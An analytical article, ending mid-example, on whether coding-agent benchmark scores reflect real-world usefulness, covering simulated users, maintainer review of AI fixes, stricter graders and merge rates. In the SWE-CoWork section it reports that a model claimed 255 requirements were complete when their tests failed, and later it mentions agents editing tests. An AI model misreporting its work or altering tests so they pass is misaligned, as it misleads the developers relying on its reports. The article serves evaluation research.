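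Kim and colleagues also emphasise that MiMo V2.5 Pro rose from fourth place to second, overtaking Qwen3.7 Plus. They put the shift between these two models at 3.7 points, but it is only 1.5 when calculated from the averages in the table. MiMo's resulting lead is half a point, too small to matter when choosing a model.

### The sentence that matters most

The researchers then ran four of the models on successive versions, each with one category fewer than the last. For bug fixes, removing the extras, the environment and the steps to reproduce lowered scores by only 1.8 points on average. Removing the desired behaviour as well lowered them by another 8.0 points, a drop that was significant for all four models.

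For feature requests, removing the motivation lowered scores by 3.4 points on average, but the drop was significant for only one model, DeepSeek V4 Flash. A feature request already describes what the new code should do, which probably explains why scores drop less when the rest is missing. The casual wording made no significant difference for any model on either kind of task.

The steps to reproduce a bug may help more than this suggests. The researchers removed them while the request still stated the desired behaviour, from which a model can often infer how to trigger the fault. Other combinations confirmed that stating the desired behaviour helps, but a developer who leaves it out may still benefit from giving the steps.

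Some of the 8-point loss probably comes from the grading, because the tests still require the behaviour that the original issue described, even though the researchers deleted that description. In the shop example, the model that hides all cancelled orders has guessed wrong about what the developer wanted, which is different from being unable to fix the search. The developer would presumably notice and say so, but RealSWE doesn't allow a second message.

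The realistic requests are also long, at 1,417 characters on average, or well over 200 words. This matches the average in SWE-chat, but a few prompts with long pasted error logs can raise an average a lot. If most real requests are much shorter, the benchmark may understate the loss. Memorization could also hide some of the loss, since a model that has memorized a Django fix doesn't need a complete description of the bug. Kim and colleagues didn't test any leading models, such as GPT-5.6 or Claude Opus 5, so it's unclear how far the result applies to them.

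An earlier project, *Saving SWE-Bench* by Garg, Steenhoek and Huang (2025), also used patterns from real interactions to turn benchmark issues into user-style requests. According to Kim and colleagues, its rewriting changed several properties of a request at once, so it can't show which change lowered a score. How far scores fall in any such study depends on how much the rewriting removes, and RealSWE keeps every error message and file path that belongs to the problem statement. The two projects also used different records of user behaviour and different models. Their estimates could therefore differ widely without either being wrong, and neither can serve as a fixed correction to SWE-bench scores.

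### Letting the user reply

Sessions in SWE-chat averaged about ten prompts, so the first request is a small part of what developers type. Some later prompts add new requirements. In *Requirements After the First Edit*, Zhang (2026) studied 3,553 of these sessions and found that roughly twice as many of the agent's earlier lines were changed or deleted after a new requirement as after comparable edits without one. The study doesn't establish that the new requirement caused the extra rework.

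Wu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *UserSWE*, tested agents in conversations of up to eight turns. A language model plays the developer, under three constraints:

- For each task, the researchers prepare a fixed pool of facts, including the symptoms and some right and wrong theories about the cause.
- After each turn, the simulated developer answers the agent's question if it asked one. Otherwise, the developer raises the most serious visible failure.
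- The manner of each message follows one of eight patterns. The developer describes the symptom clearly or vaguely, and offers a correct theory of the cause, a wrong one, one that is off target, or none.

The researchers measured how often real developers use each pattern, and how they switch between patterns, in 20,859 sessions with a commercial coding assistant. They sampled the sequence of patterns for each task in advance, so every agent faced the same sequence on that task.

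The order of the agents depended on how many turns they had. Claude Fable 5.1 solved the most tasks in one turn, 31.9% of 72. GPT-6 Astra solved the most by the eighth turn, 81.9%, while Claude Opus 5 led at most points in between. Wu and colleagues also calculated a score that rewards speed. With a limit of K turns, a task solved after k turns earns

(K + 1 − k) / K

so with a limit of eight, success on the third turn earns 0.75 and success on the eighth 0.125. A turn in which the agent changes no code counts as half. On this measure, Opus 5 came first, Fable 5.1 second and GPT-6 Astra fourth.

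The one-turn scores are low partly because of the design. Twenty-two of the tasks include a second, related issue with its own follow-up information, so an agent has little chance of finishing in one turn. The high scores by the eighth turn may be inflated, because the simulated developer uses the results of the hidden tests to choose what to say. A real developer has no such tests and may not notice a failure.

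Opus 5 also took turns with GPT-5.6 Sol at writing the simulated developer's messages and judging the results. The judgments depend mainly on running the tests, which limits favouritism, but an agent might still follow messages from its own model more easily.

*SWE-DIVE* (Brehme, Steenhoek and Breu, 2026) used three roles based on behaviour in SWE-chat: a nitpicker who makes precise corrections, a vague requester, and someone whose goal changes partway through. On one Astropy bug, the vague requests led the agent to rewrite far more than necessary. It fixed the bug but broke ten tests that had passed before. The same agent solved the task with a one-line change when given the original issue. The three roles had similar success rates across the full pilot of 11 tasks, but the sample is too small to show a difference between them.

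### A simulated software company

A developer who joins a company rarely gets the whole task from one person. *SWE-CoWork* (Lei and colleagues, 2026) imitates this with 101 assignments in 101 real repositories and 11 programming languages. Each assignment takes place in a simulated engineering organisation with 26 colleagues, each with a particular job and limited knowledge. The agent starts with a short handoff note and has to find the requirements in conversations and workplace records, resolve contradictions between them, write the code and report what it has done.

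*Coding-Agenten scheitern an Rückfragen im Team* (Cornelißen, 2026), a German article about the benchmark, describes the scale of an assignment. The handoff note has about 200 words, and the important requirements are spread over six colleagues on average. The reference solution adds nearly 3,000 lines of code in 60 files. The agent has eight hours, and an assignment counts as complete only if all its tests pass.

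The table shows results for the three best of the eleven models. The last two columns come from a separate experiment in which two of the models received all the requirements at the start.

| Model | New tests passed | Assignments completed | New tests passed, all requirements given | Assignments completed, all requirements given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.9% | 8 | about 79% | 8 |
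| Claude Opus 5.5 | 63.8% | 7 | not tested | not tested |
| Seed Evolving | 39.1% | 1 | about 55% | 1 |

The "new tests" are the fail-to-pass tests. None of the other eight models completed more than one assignment. DeepSeek V4 Pro sent its colleagues no messages on average, so it obtained only about 2% of the requirements they held.

On average, Opus 5.5 sent 93% of its first questions to the colleague responsible but obtained only 64% of the requirements that colleagues held. In 153 of the 450 cases where a colleague asked it to wait, it never followed up.

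Its reports were also unreliable. Of the 826 requirements it reported as complete, 255 failed their tests. Assuming the tests were fair, a developer who trusted those reports would have wrongly accepted nearly a third of these requirements as complete.

### How much the all-or-nothing rule explains

The gap between passing 63% of the tests and completing 8% of the assignments could come entirely from the rule that an assignment counts as complete only when every part is right. If a model gets each part right 63% of the time, independently of the others, it completes 10% of five-part assignments (0.63⁵) and 6% of six-part ones (0.63⁶). The real assignments seem to be larger than that. If the 826 requirements that Opus 5.5 reported as complete came from one attempt at each assignment, it reported about eight per assignment.

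The experiment with complete requirements doesn't fit this simple model. GPT-6 Astra's share of tests passed rose to 79%. If assignments had five or six independent parts, its completion rate should have risen to between 24% and 31%, but it completed eight assignments, the same number as before. The extra passes must have gone almost entirely to assignments that still had at least one failure.

GPT-6 Astra therefore seems to get something wrong in nearly every assignment, even when it has the requirements. It may fail at a difficult part of a very large change or break features that already worked. Tests that demand details missing from the requirements, like those in the SWE-bench audits, would produce the same pattern. The analysis of Opus 5.5 points to trouble with the coding itself. In 56% of the failed tests that the researchers could trace to a requirement, the agent knew the requirement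 but implemented it incorrectly.

The rule also produces large gaps in ordinary coding tests without simulated colleagues. On ExpertCrowd-SWE, for example, Opus 5.5's average score was more than twice its share of runs with full marks. *Top AI Coding Agents Pass the Tests but Finish Fewer Than 8%* (Faisal, 2026) reports that agents averaged 78.1% on Stripe Evals, a test of payment integrations, and passed every check in 29.4% of runs.

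The more useful figure depends on whether someone will review the code. A developer who reviews and finishes it can benefit from an agent that gets most of it right, but someone who plans to hand over a whole assignment and use the result unread needs to know the completion rate.

### Simulated people

UserSWE and SWE-CoWork replace one artificial element, the complete issue report, with another. GPT-5.6 Terra plays all 26 colleagues in SWE-CoWork, and Cornelißen notes that the study doesn't examine whether real colleagues would answer differently. They might volunteer information that a simulated colleague withholds, forget a question, or lose patience with an agent that keeps asking.

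There is some evidence that replacing real developers with simulated users matters. Wu and colleagues cite earlier studies in which simulated users differed from real developers, and in which the choice of simulated personality substantially changed measured performance. Their own statistics make the mix of clear and vague messages more realistic, but don't show that a real developer would have sent the same message at the same point. Showing that would require giving the same tasks to agents with real and simulated developers and comparing the results.

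In SWE-CoWork's experiment with complete requirements, the two models no longer depended on simulated colleagues for information, but they still completed no more assignments. Unrealistic colleagues may have lowered the share of tests passed, but they can't be the main reason these models finished so few assignments.

Results from real project records agree with this. In the benchmark from *Take It From Here* (2026), an agent takes over an existing project and has to work out the current requirements from privacy-protected records of the people who worked on it. Six agent configurations delivered complete results in 4.95% of cases on average, and in 8.11% when given the correct requirements. With 37 targets per configuration, these percentages correspond to 11 and 18 of 222 runs. The agents' code usually built successfully and left existing features working, so the main difficulty was the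 new behaviour.

Strict grading and simulated colleagues don't always produce such low scores. *ORGWorld* (Wong, 2026) gave 18 models 56 simulated workdays of general office work, each with 15 colleagues and nine business systems. A workday counts as completed only if the agent meets every responsibility and does nothing forbidden. Claude Fable 5.2, one of the newest models, completed 69.6% of the workdays and Gemini 4 Carbon 55.4%, while 13 models stayed below 20%. Those workdays don't require a 3,000-line change to a program, so we can't infer from Fable 5.2's score how many of the SWE-CoWork assignments it could finish.

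## Whether code that passes its tests would be accepted

METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, took fixes that agents had written for SWE-bench Verified and asked the projects' maintainers whether they would accept them. Unlike RealSWE, which changed the requests and kept the tests, this study kept the tasks and the code the same, so any difference between the test results and the maintainers' decisions comes from the grading.

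### Four maintainers and 296 fixes

Two of the four maintainers work on scikit-learn, one on the documentation generator Sphinx, and one on the testing tool pytest. These projects supply 95 of the 500 Verified tasks. The fixes came from five models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. Judging by the published counts, 265 of the 296 fixes had probably passed the benchmark's tests, and the other 31, which had failed, probably served as a separate check.

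The maintainers reviewed each fix on GitHub and either accepted it or requested changes. METR didn't tell them who had written it, although the style may sometimes have shown that it was a model. The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human fixes (the gold patches), which the projects had merged years earlier.

METR made allowances for the agents by deleting debugging files they had left behind and asking the maintainers to overlook the absence of tests that a project would normally require.

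### How 34% becomes 50%

The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human changes, all of which the projects had previously merged. Reviewers evidently disagree about what is good enough, so METR divides each model's acceptance rate by the human rate. If the maintainers accept a model's fixes for 34% of the issues, its adjusted score is 34/68, or 50%. Test scores need no adjustment because all the human changes pass the tests.

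On average, the models' acceptance rate was 34.9 percentage points below their test score before this adjustment and 24.2 points below it afterwards. These gaps imply an average test score of about 57.6%, with an acceptance rate of about 22.7% before the adjustment and 33.4% after it. The maintainers therefore accepted roughly 39% of the models' fixes that passed the tests, compared with 68% of the human changes.

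The human rate is based on only 47 changes, so its margin of error is about 13 points either way. METR's error bars don't include this uncertainty. Across that range, the adjusted gap would be about 16 to 30 points, which is still large.

The comparison with human changes is also a little unfair to the models, because a gold patch has usually been discussed and revised, while each agent had one attempt and no feedback. A human developer's first draft would probably score below 68% too. METR therefore does not conclude that the models cannot write acceptable code, and thinks better prompting could fix many of the problems.

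### Reasons for rejection

For each rejected fix, the maintainers recorded whether the main problem was that it didn't resolve the issue, broke other code, or was poor-quality code, for example because it was long-winded or ignored the project's conventions.

Some of the rejected fixes didn't work, a fault that better tests could catch. SWE-ABS found the same fault when its stricter tests rejected about a fifth of the fixes that had passed. Tests help much less with poorly written code, because two programs can behave identically even when one is far harder to maintain.

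The problems with the fixes varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests much more often than 3.5 Sonnet, but the maintainers also found more passing fixes that didn't resolve the issue. They accepted Opus 4's fixes barely more often than 3.7 Sonnet's, but many of its failures were now only in code quality. Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly on code quality, where GPT-5 was well behind the Claude models.

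The maintainers' fussiness about final details doesn't explain the gap. They also estimated how close each fix was to being acceptable, and METR repeated the analysis counting any fix they rated above 80% as a success. About 85% of the human changes met this lower standard, and the models' adjusted results were very similar to the main ones.

The gap varied a lot by project, from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest, with Sphinx at 23. Sphinx and pytest had only one reviewer each, so the data cannot show whether their larger gaps reflect the project's standards or the strictness of that reviewer.

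### Whether acceptance is improving more slowly

Acceptance rose more slowly than test scores, by 9.6 points a year. If that continued, benchmark progress would increasingly overstate practical progress. But the standard error is 5.5 points, and the trend is based on five models. Without GPT-5, which was not the leading model on this benchmark when it came out, the difference shrinks to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1. In scikit-learn, acceptance improved faster than test scores. METR calls the evidence for a slower rise in acceptance weak, which seems right.

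METR also converted the results into time horizons. A model's time horizon is the time a person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. For Sonnet 4.5 it was about 50 minutes when success meant passing the tests and 8 minutes when it meant being accepted by the maintainers. Neither figure is precise, because most Verified tasks take a person less than an hour and the range of lengths is too narrow to fit a reliable curve.

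The review conditions were artificial in other ways. The maintainers had no continuous integration, the automatic checks that normally run on every proposed change. The issues were also old, so the maintainers may have recognised some of the fixes. The newest model, Sonnet 4.5, dates from September 2025. Joel Becker, one of the researchers, expects progress in AI to close even large gaps of this kind quickly, according to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*.

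### One wrongly rejected fix in 27 issues

In its main analysis, METR assumes that the maintainers would reject any fix that failed the tests. To check this, it had them review the 31 failing fixes, which covered 27 issues, and they found a valid fix for only one issue (3.7%). OpenAI, by contrast, found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138 hard tasks it audited.

OpenAI and METR studied different samples. OpenAI chose tasks that its o3 model often failed, and unfair tests can cause a model to fail. METR's 31 fixes came from a pilot and a later check, not a random draw, and covered only three projects. OpenAI's printed examples of unfair tests come from two other projects, Pylint and SymPy.

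The two groups also answered different questions. OpenAI's engineers asked whether a task's tests could reject some correct fix, while METR's maintainers judged a particular fix, which might be wrong even if the tests were unfair. The maintainers were also deciding whether to merge the fix, so if the tests rejected one that worked but was badly written, that rejection could count as correct. They turned down most of the fixes that passed the tests, so they would probably also have turned down many working fixes that failed them.

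A result of 1 in 27 is compatible with a true rate as high as about 19%. The models failed the tests on about 42% of their attempts. If the maintainers would have accepted 19% of those failed attempts, the share of all attempts accepted would rise by about 8 points, and the unadjusted gap would shrink from 35 points to about 27. Unfair tests could account for part of METR's gap, but probably not most of it.

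### FrontierCode

Hiring maintainers to review code from every new model would be slow and expensive. FrontierCode, which the company Cognition released in June 2026, is meant to build their judgement into an automatic grader. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan et al., 2026) describes 150 tasks from 36 open-source projects. More than 20 developers who maintain these projects wrote the tasks and grading criteria, spending over 40 hours on each task.

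Ordinary tests check whether the change works, and the project's own tools check that it builds and follows the formatting rules. Other criteria limit which files the agent may edit and how much it may add. The grader also runs the tests the agent wrote on the unfixed code, where they have to fail, since a test that passes there hasn't detected the problem. A language model judges readability and design against criteria the maintainer wrote.

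To avoid unfair rejections, another language model can adapt the tests to the names the agent chose. This should help with tasks like the Pylint one, whose tests require a particular function name, though the model can make mistakes when it edits the tests.

The maintainer marks some criteria as blockers, which a change must meet to be merged. A solution that misses any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the weighted share of the criteria it meets.

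One task shows how strict this can be. The agent must create a function, `LOG_WARNING()`, and use it for every warning in a C++ program. For a warning that runs over several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line and sent the rest directly to `std::cerr`, the standard channel for error messages. The output is exactly what the maintainer wanted. But if someone later changed `LOG_WARNING()` to write to a file, only the first line would go there. Opus 4.8 missed a blocker and scored zero. A human reviewer would probably have left a comment, and the author could have fixed it in a minute.

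Opus 4.8, the best model at the launch, scored 51.8% on all 150 tasks, 34.3% on the hardest 100 and 13.4% on the hardest 50, where GPT-5.5 scored 6.3%. These averages imply that Opus 4.8 scored about 87% on the easiest 50, so the much-quoted 13.4% depends heavily on which tasks are included.

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), published in October, uses larger tasks from more projects than the previous version, 1.1, and has 43% more blockers. The table shows how some newer models did on both versions.

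| Model | Version 2.0 | Version 1.1 | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 54.6% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 53.3% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 28.6% | 47.6% | 19.0 |
| SWE-2 | 23.9% | 50.0% | 26.1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 19.3% | 43.9% | 24.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 17.7% | 44.2% | 26.5 |

Opus 5.5 leads DeepSeek V4.1 Flash by 26 points on FrontierCode 2.0, compared with 11 points on version 1.1. Stricter quality standards, harder tasks, or both may explain the larger lead. We can't tell which from the scores, because they don't separate broken code from code that works but is badly written.

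Cognition has a commercial interest here. It sells the coding agent Devin and trains its own models, so it gains if customers decide that passing tests isn't enough, and gains more if its products do well on the alternative. The scores show no obvious favouritism. SWE-2, which appears to be Cognition's own model, fell from third place to sixth of eight in the new version.

Lu and colleagues say in one place that Cognition's FrontierCode has 81% fewer false accepts than SWE-Bench Pro, and in another that it has 81% fewer grading errors of all kinds than other leading benchmarks. Outsiders can't test either claim because the tasks are private.

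FrontierCode also has no published score for human-written changes, which is METR's most useful safeguard. In 80% of the version 2.0 tasks, the reference solution differs from the change the project merged, often because reviewers found cases that the original change had missed. The benchmark's standard may therefore be higher than the projects' own. Without knowing how the original changes would score, we can't say whether 45.5% is far below ordinary human work or fairly close to it.

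### Merge rates in live projects

*When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (2026) examines 33,596 pull requests that five coding agents opened on GitHub, nearly all in the first seven months of 2025. Developers had merged 71.5% of them, closed 21.6% without merging and left 6.9% open.

That average mostly reflects OpenAI's Codex, which opened 21,799 of the pull requests and had a merge rate of 82.6%, compared with 53.8% for Devin and 43.0% for GitHub Copilot. Without Codex, the overall rate is about 51%. Merge rates also vary with the kind of work. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) reports rates of 84% for documentation, 64% for bug fixes and 55% for performance improvements in the same data.

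Even the 64% for bug fixes is far above the 39% of passing fixes that METR's maintainers accepted, but the figures don't measure the same thing, because in many cases nobody independent looked at the code. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (Russo, 2026) found that only 39.7% of these pull requests drew a review or comment from another account, and that 58% of the merged ones were merged within six minutes. Codex, Cursor and Claude Code open pull requests from the account of the developer who started them, and that developer may also have the right to merge them.

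Agents' pull requests are a selective sample even before review. Developers choose which tasks to give an agent and can discard a bad result without opening a pull request, whereas a benchmark counts every attempt.

Agents also work in different projects from the average human contributor. *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (2026) shows how much this can distort comparisons between the two for infrastructure code, the files that software uses to set up servers and networks.

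| Author of the pull request | Pull requests | Merged | Difference from humans, all projects | Difference within the same project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 199,343 | 78.9% | | |
| Agent, not disclosed | 27,842 | 87.4% | +8.5 points | −4.0 points |
| Agent, disclosed | 10,779 | 76.3% | −2.6 points | −10.4 points |

Undisclosed agents seem to get their pull requests merged more often than people do overall, but less often within the same project. This can happen only if a larger share of the agents' pull requests goes to projects that merge nearly everything. Disclosed agents trail people by more, perhaps because reviewers distrust AI-written code, but developers may also disclose an agent's involvement more often in stricter projects or for different kinds of work.

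*Merged, Not Measured* (2026) compares 1,059 agent and 953 human pull requests reviewed by the same maintainers. Someone other than the author approved 35% of the agents' changes and 53% of the humans'. After approval, about 95% of both were merged. Most of the remaining difference in merge rates comes from changes that nobody else approved. Of these, 61% of the humans' changes were still merged, usually by their author, compared with 12% of the agents'. These figures imply overall merge rates of about 80% for humans and 41% for agents. This 39-point gap is about twice the approval gap because it also reflects who has permission to merge.

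Pull requests are also sometimes rejected for reasons other than the quality of the code. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites a hand-checked sample in which many rejected agent pull requests were duplicates or had been abandoned by reviewers. It also cites a fairer comparison, in which projects merged pull requests made with Claude Code less often than those the same developers wrote themselves.

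Merged code can still have problems. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) cites a study in which 22.7% of the problems that agents had introduced were still in the latest version of the projects. The study covered problems that static analysis, an automatic search for suspicious code, could detect.

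## Working out what a reported score says about your own code

A team choosing a coding model usually starts with public scores, which are measured on other people's projects. To judge how well those scores apply to its own code, the team can compare the benchmark's tasks with its own code changes, check whether other benchmarks rank the models the same way, and look at how the score was produced. It can then test the models on work it has already finished.

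### Comparing the benchmark's tasks with your own

A score depends on the mix of tasks, so the team first needs to know how closely that mix resembles its own work. Labels such as "bug fix" and "new feature" are too broad to show this. Shayanfar, Gallaba and Hassan (2026), in *Choosing Coding-Agent Benchmarks for Practice*, instead measured three properties of the reference solutions. Spread is how widely a change is distributed across a project's files and directories. Novelty is the share of changed lines that are additions. Centrality covers how connected, complex and frequently edited the affected code is.

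Suppose a shop's developers fix their order search by changing two files. They add 24 lines and delete 6 in `shop/orders/search.py`, and add 6 and delete 4 in `shop/api/views.py`. The table gives the study's seven measures for this patch, using invented figures for the rest of the project.

| Axis | Measure | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread | Entropy: how evenly the changed lines are divided among the files | 30 lines in one file, 10 in the other | 0.81 |
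| Spread | Radius: share of the project's directories on the paths to the changed files | 3 of 60 | 0.05 |
| Novelty | Added lines as a share of all changed lines | 30 of 40 | 0.75 |
| Centrality | Fan-in: share of the project's internal imports that point to the changed files | 5 of 250 | 0.02 |
| Centrality | Fan-out: share of those imports that the changed files make | 15 of 250 | 0.06 |
| Centrality | Churn: share of commits in the past 180 days that touched either file | 12 of 80 | 0.15 |
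| Centrality | Mass: the changed functions' share of the project's code, weighted by size and complexity | 90 of 9,000 | 0.01 |

The entropy of a patch that changes n files is

H = −(1 / log₂ n) × Σ pₖ log₂ pₖ

where pₖ is the share of the changed lines in file k. Here the shares are 0.75 and 0.25. An even split would give 1, and a patch to a single file counts as 0. High Novelty doesn't mean that the work was inventive, because a new comment counts as much as a new algorithm.

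Shayanfar and colleagues calculated these measures for 2,487 tasks from five Python benchmarks. They also ran six combinations of model and agent scaffold on every task, for a total of 14,922 runs.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Where the tasks come from | Names and inputs of new functions supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | Issues and the changes that resolved them | No |
| SWE-Gym Lite | 230 | The same, from other projects | No |
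| FEA-Bench | 1,401 | Pull requests that add functions or classes | Yes |
| FeatBench | 156 | Pull requests that change existing functions without adding or removing any | No |
| FeatureBench | 200 | Working code that the researchers deleted | For most tasks |

Every pair of benchmarks differed on at least two of the three axes. SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Gym Lite differed on all three, although both consist mainly of bug fixes. A difference counted if it was statistically significant and at least 0.2 standard deviations. That is a low threshold, so two benchmarks that differ can still have many similar tasks.

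### How the construction rules shape the tasks

The rules for building each benchmark explain many of these differences. *FEA-Bench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) includes a pull request only if new functions or classes made up more than a quarter of the edited lines and GPT-4o classified its purpose as a new feature. New functions and classes make up 68% of the edited lines in FEA-Bench, compared with 15% in SWE-bench Verified. FEA-Bench also has the lowest Centrality of the three feature benchmarks, probably because new code has little history and few other files depend on it.

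In *FeatureBench*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recorded which functions each of a project's tests called. They deleted the functions that only the chosen feature needed, kept those that other tests also used, and checked that the feature's tests then failed while the others still passed. The agent has to write the missing code again. The reference solution restores deleted code, so nearly all of its changes are additions and its Novelty is close to 1. FeatBench allows only changes to existing functions, and its Novelty is closer to that of the bug fixes in SWE-Gym Lite.

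Claude Opus 4.5 solved 74.4% of SWE-bench tasks but only 11.0% of FeatureBench tasks. The deletion method accounts for only part of FeatureBench's difficulty. Zhou and colleagues also required at least 100 missing lines and 10 failing tests per task, and an agent has to pass every test to solve a task. Opus 4.5 passed 43% of the feature tests on average. A team shouldn't expect an 11% success rate if it mostly makes small repairs, or 74% if it delegates whole features.

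The three axes don't capture how much help the agent receives, because they describe only the reference solution. FEA-Bench supplies names and inputs so that the tests can call the new code. This avoids some unfair rejections, but it also gives the agent part of the design. In its successful runs, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote patches about the same size as the reference on FEA-Bench and larger ones on FeatBench, which supplies no such hints. Shayanfar and colleagues didn't test the same tasks with and without hints, so other differences between the benchmarks may explain the difference in patch size. Still, a team whose requests rarely name functions should look for a benchmark that doesn't name them either.

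The programming language of the test tasks matters too. In *BenchBrowser*, Diddee, Yauney and colleagues (2026) built a search tool for about 70,000 items from more than 20 benchmark collections. When they searched for function-writing tasks, a language model judged 87% of the top results relevant for Python, 29% for Java and 10% for Go. A Go team may therefore learn very little from a high "coding" score. This is a problem of content validity, the degree to which a test covers all parts of the skill it is supposed to measure.

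Even a close match doesn't predict success. Successful runs tended to involve changes with lower Spread and Centrality, but the associations were modest (0.14 to 0.35 on a scale from 0 to 1). The measures also don't account for vague requirements or knowledge of the business. They are mainly useful for showing which kinds of change a benchmark leaves out.

### Checking whether the rankings agree

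If two benchmarks measure the same skill, they should rank models in roughly the same order. Researchers call this convergent validity. A team can check for it by comparing its candidate models on two or more benchmarks that resemble its work. If the order changes, the benchmarks may measure different skills, or the models may be too close to rank.

Diddee and colleagues found that rankings sometimes reversed because two tests had different scoring rules or covered different skills under the same name. Their search for "writing programs", for example, returned both short HumanEval functions and a prompt about a coding interview.

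Training a model for one benchmark can also make rankings differ between benchmarks. Shibaev and colleagues studied seven models trained to resolve software issues, which had improved on SWE-bench Verified. On contest problems and three kinds of Django task, these models did worse than the models they were built from in 18 of 28 comparisons, and none improved on all four kinds of task.

| Kind of task | Models that improved | Models that got worse |
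|---|---|---|
| Write a Django method from its description | 6 | 1 |
| Complete a half-written Django method | 1 | 6 |
| Repair a broken Django method | 1 | 6 |
| Solve contest problems (LiveCodeBench) | 2 | 5 |

The evidence shows little transfer of skill, but it does not show general harm. Some skill may have carried over to writing a method from its description, though the six gains were all under 5 points. Each model attempted each of the 359 Django tasks once, so a score near 65% has a standard error of about 2.5 points, and most of the small gains and losses could be chance.

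The researchers also trained two models on each kind of Django task separately. Scores on the trained task rose every time, but scores on other tasks fell in 13 of 18 comparisons. Training a 32-billion-parameter model to complete methods raised its completion score from 60% to 75% but lowered its repair score from 47% to 25%. Some of the large losses came from small models that had stopped following the required answer format.

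These were open models with at most 32 billion parameters and narrow training. The leading companies train on a much wider range of tasks, so their models may transfer skills better. But a buyer usually can't see what a company trained its model on. High scores on several kinds of task are better evidence of broad skill than one high score.

### Checking the evidence behind the score

A benchmark can contain the right tasks and still produce the wrong score. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, published a checklist for finding such faults in tests of AI agents. It covers three areas:

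- Task validity means that an agent can solve a task if, and only if, it has the skill in question. The checks include whether the agent can find the answer in its environment, whether the tools work, and whether someone has shown that the task is solvable.
- Outcome validity means that the grader passes an answer if, and only if, the answer is right. For code, the checks cover the quality of the tests, how much of the program they exercise, and whether they give the same result each time.
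- Reporting covers what the benchmark's makers disclose about its limits and how to interpret its scores.

The researchers applied the checklist to ten popular benchmarks. Seven had faults in task validity, seven in outcome validity, and all ten had gaps in reporting. In the airline part of τ-bench, a test of customer service, some requests are impossible and the agent is supposed to refuse them. An agent that did nothing passed 38% of the tasks, more than an agent based on GPT-4o did. On SWE-Lancer, a coding benchmark, an agent could score 100% without completing any task.

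Such faults can also make scores too low. Zhu and colleagues cite one case in which rigid assumptions about the answer format lowered scores by 5.3%, and another in which limits on website access stopped agents from finishing tasks. The checklist gives every item one point, however serious the fault, so the total doesn't show how far a score is off.

Outsiders often lack the information to make these checks. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (2026) rated papers from 0 to 1 on how fully they described their testing methods. Agent benchmarks averaged 0.38, and older kinds of benchmark averaged 0.66. None of the agent benchmarks fully specified the software that ran its tests, and none disclosed the cost. The study is a small pilot with a new rating scheme.

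In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) proposes that no one publish a leaderboard without an audit trail. The trail would describe how people reviewed the tasks and what they removed, which unstated details the tests require, what protects against leaks, and how uncertain the scores are. It would also include a separate score for any part of the benchmark that is cleaner than the rest.

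Ganhotra wants the same rule for companies' internal benchmarks. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.5, it reported 73.1% on "Expert-SWE (Internal)", compared with 68.5% for GPT-5.4, but disclosed nothing about the tasks or how it had checked them. A buyer can't tell whether that 4.6-point gain is relevant to its own work. OpenAI also published its audits of the SWE-bench family without the verdict on each task, which the proposal would require.

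A full audit trail could conflict with keeping tasks secret, since publishing the tests and their hidden requirements helps later models learn them. Publishing a sample of the tasks and letting an independent auditor inspect the rest would preserve some transparency and some secrecy. Even a perfect audit would show only that a benchmark accurately measures performance on its own tasks.

The evidence should also identify the agent scaffold. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) analysed public results from SWE-bench Verified in *Coding Agents Have Converged*. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved between 168 and 317 of the 500 tasks, depending on which of nine scaffolds it used. That range of 29.8 percentage points is more than three times the gap between first and thirtieth place on the leaderboard. Different teams built the scaffolds at different times, so the comparison doesn't isolate the scaffold's effect,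 but the model alone clearly doesn't determine the score.

### Testing the models on finished work

The most direct evidence comes from changes that the team has already made. For each one, it restores the project to its earlier state, gives the agent the original request and compares the result with what the developers accepted. Most models are unlikely to have trained on private code. Several choices affect whether the result is useful:

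- The team should keep each request as the developer wrote it, and include only information that was available at the time. Shayanfar and colleagues recommend recording changes that lack a request or tests as gaps, because silently dropping them could leave an easier set than the real workload.
- It should hide the later project history, or the agent may find the answer there.
- It should use the scaffold it plans to deploy. In the results that Liu and colleagues analysed, the better of two scaffolds with one model was sometimes the worse one with another.
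- It should decide beforehand how to count runs that time out, and report how many there were.
- It should grade the saved code, never the agent's own account of its success, and reject patches that edit the tests.
- If reviewers judge the patches, they should also judge the original human changes without knowing which is which, to provide a human baseline.

Reviewers should look closely at unusually large or small patches, but size alone isn't a fault. On FeatureBench, Opus 4.6 often passed with less code than the reference, perhaps partly because comments and documentation make up a third of the reference lines.

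### How many tasks are enough

Suppose a model solves 70 of 100 tasks. Another 100 tasks of the same kind would probably give a slightly different score. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a benchmark's tasks as a random sample from a much larger set. The standard error is

√(0.7 × 0.3 / 100) = 0.046

or 4.6 percentage points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of error of about 9 points, so the model's success rate on the larger set could plausibly be anywhere from 61 to 79%. Halving the margin takes four times as many tasks.

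A comparison between two models is even less certain if they attempt different tasks, because both scores contain sampling error. If each model attempts 100 tasks and scores near 70%, their scores have to differ by about 13 points for the difference to be statistically significant. Liu and colleagues estimate that the true difference has to be about 17 points for such a test to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

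Giving both models the same tasks usually helps, because then neither scores higher just by getting easier ones. Suppose model A solves 70 of the 100 tasks and model B solves 60, as follows.

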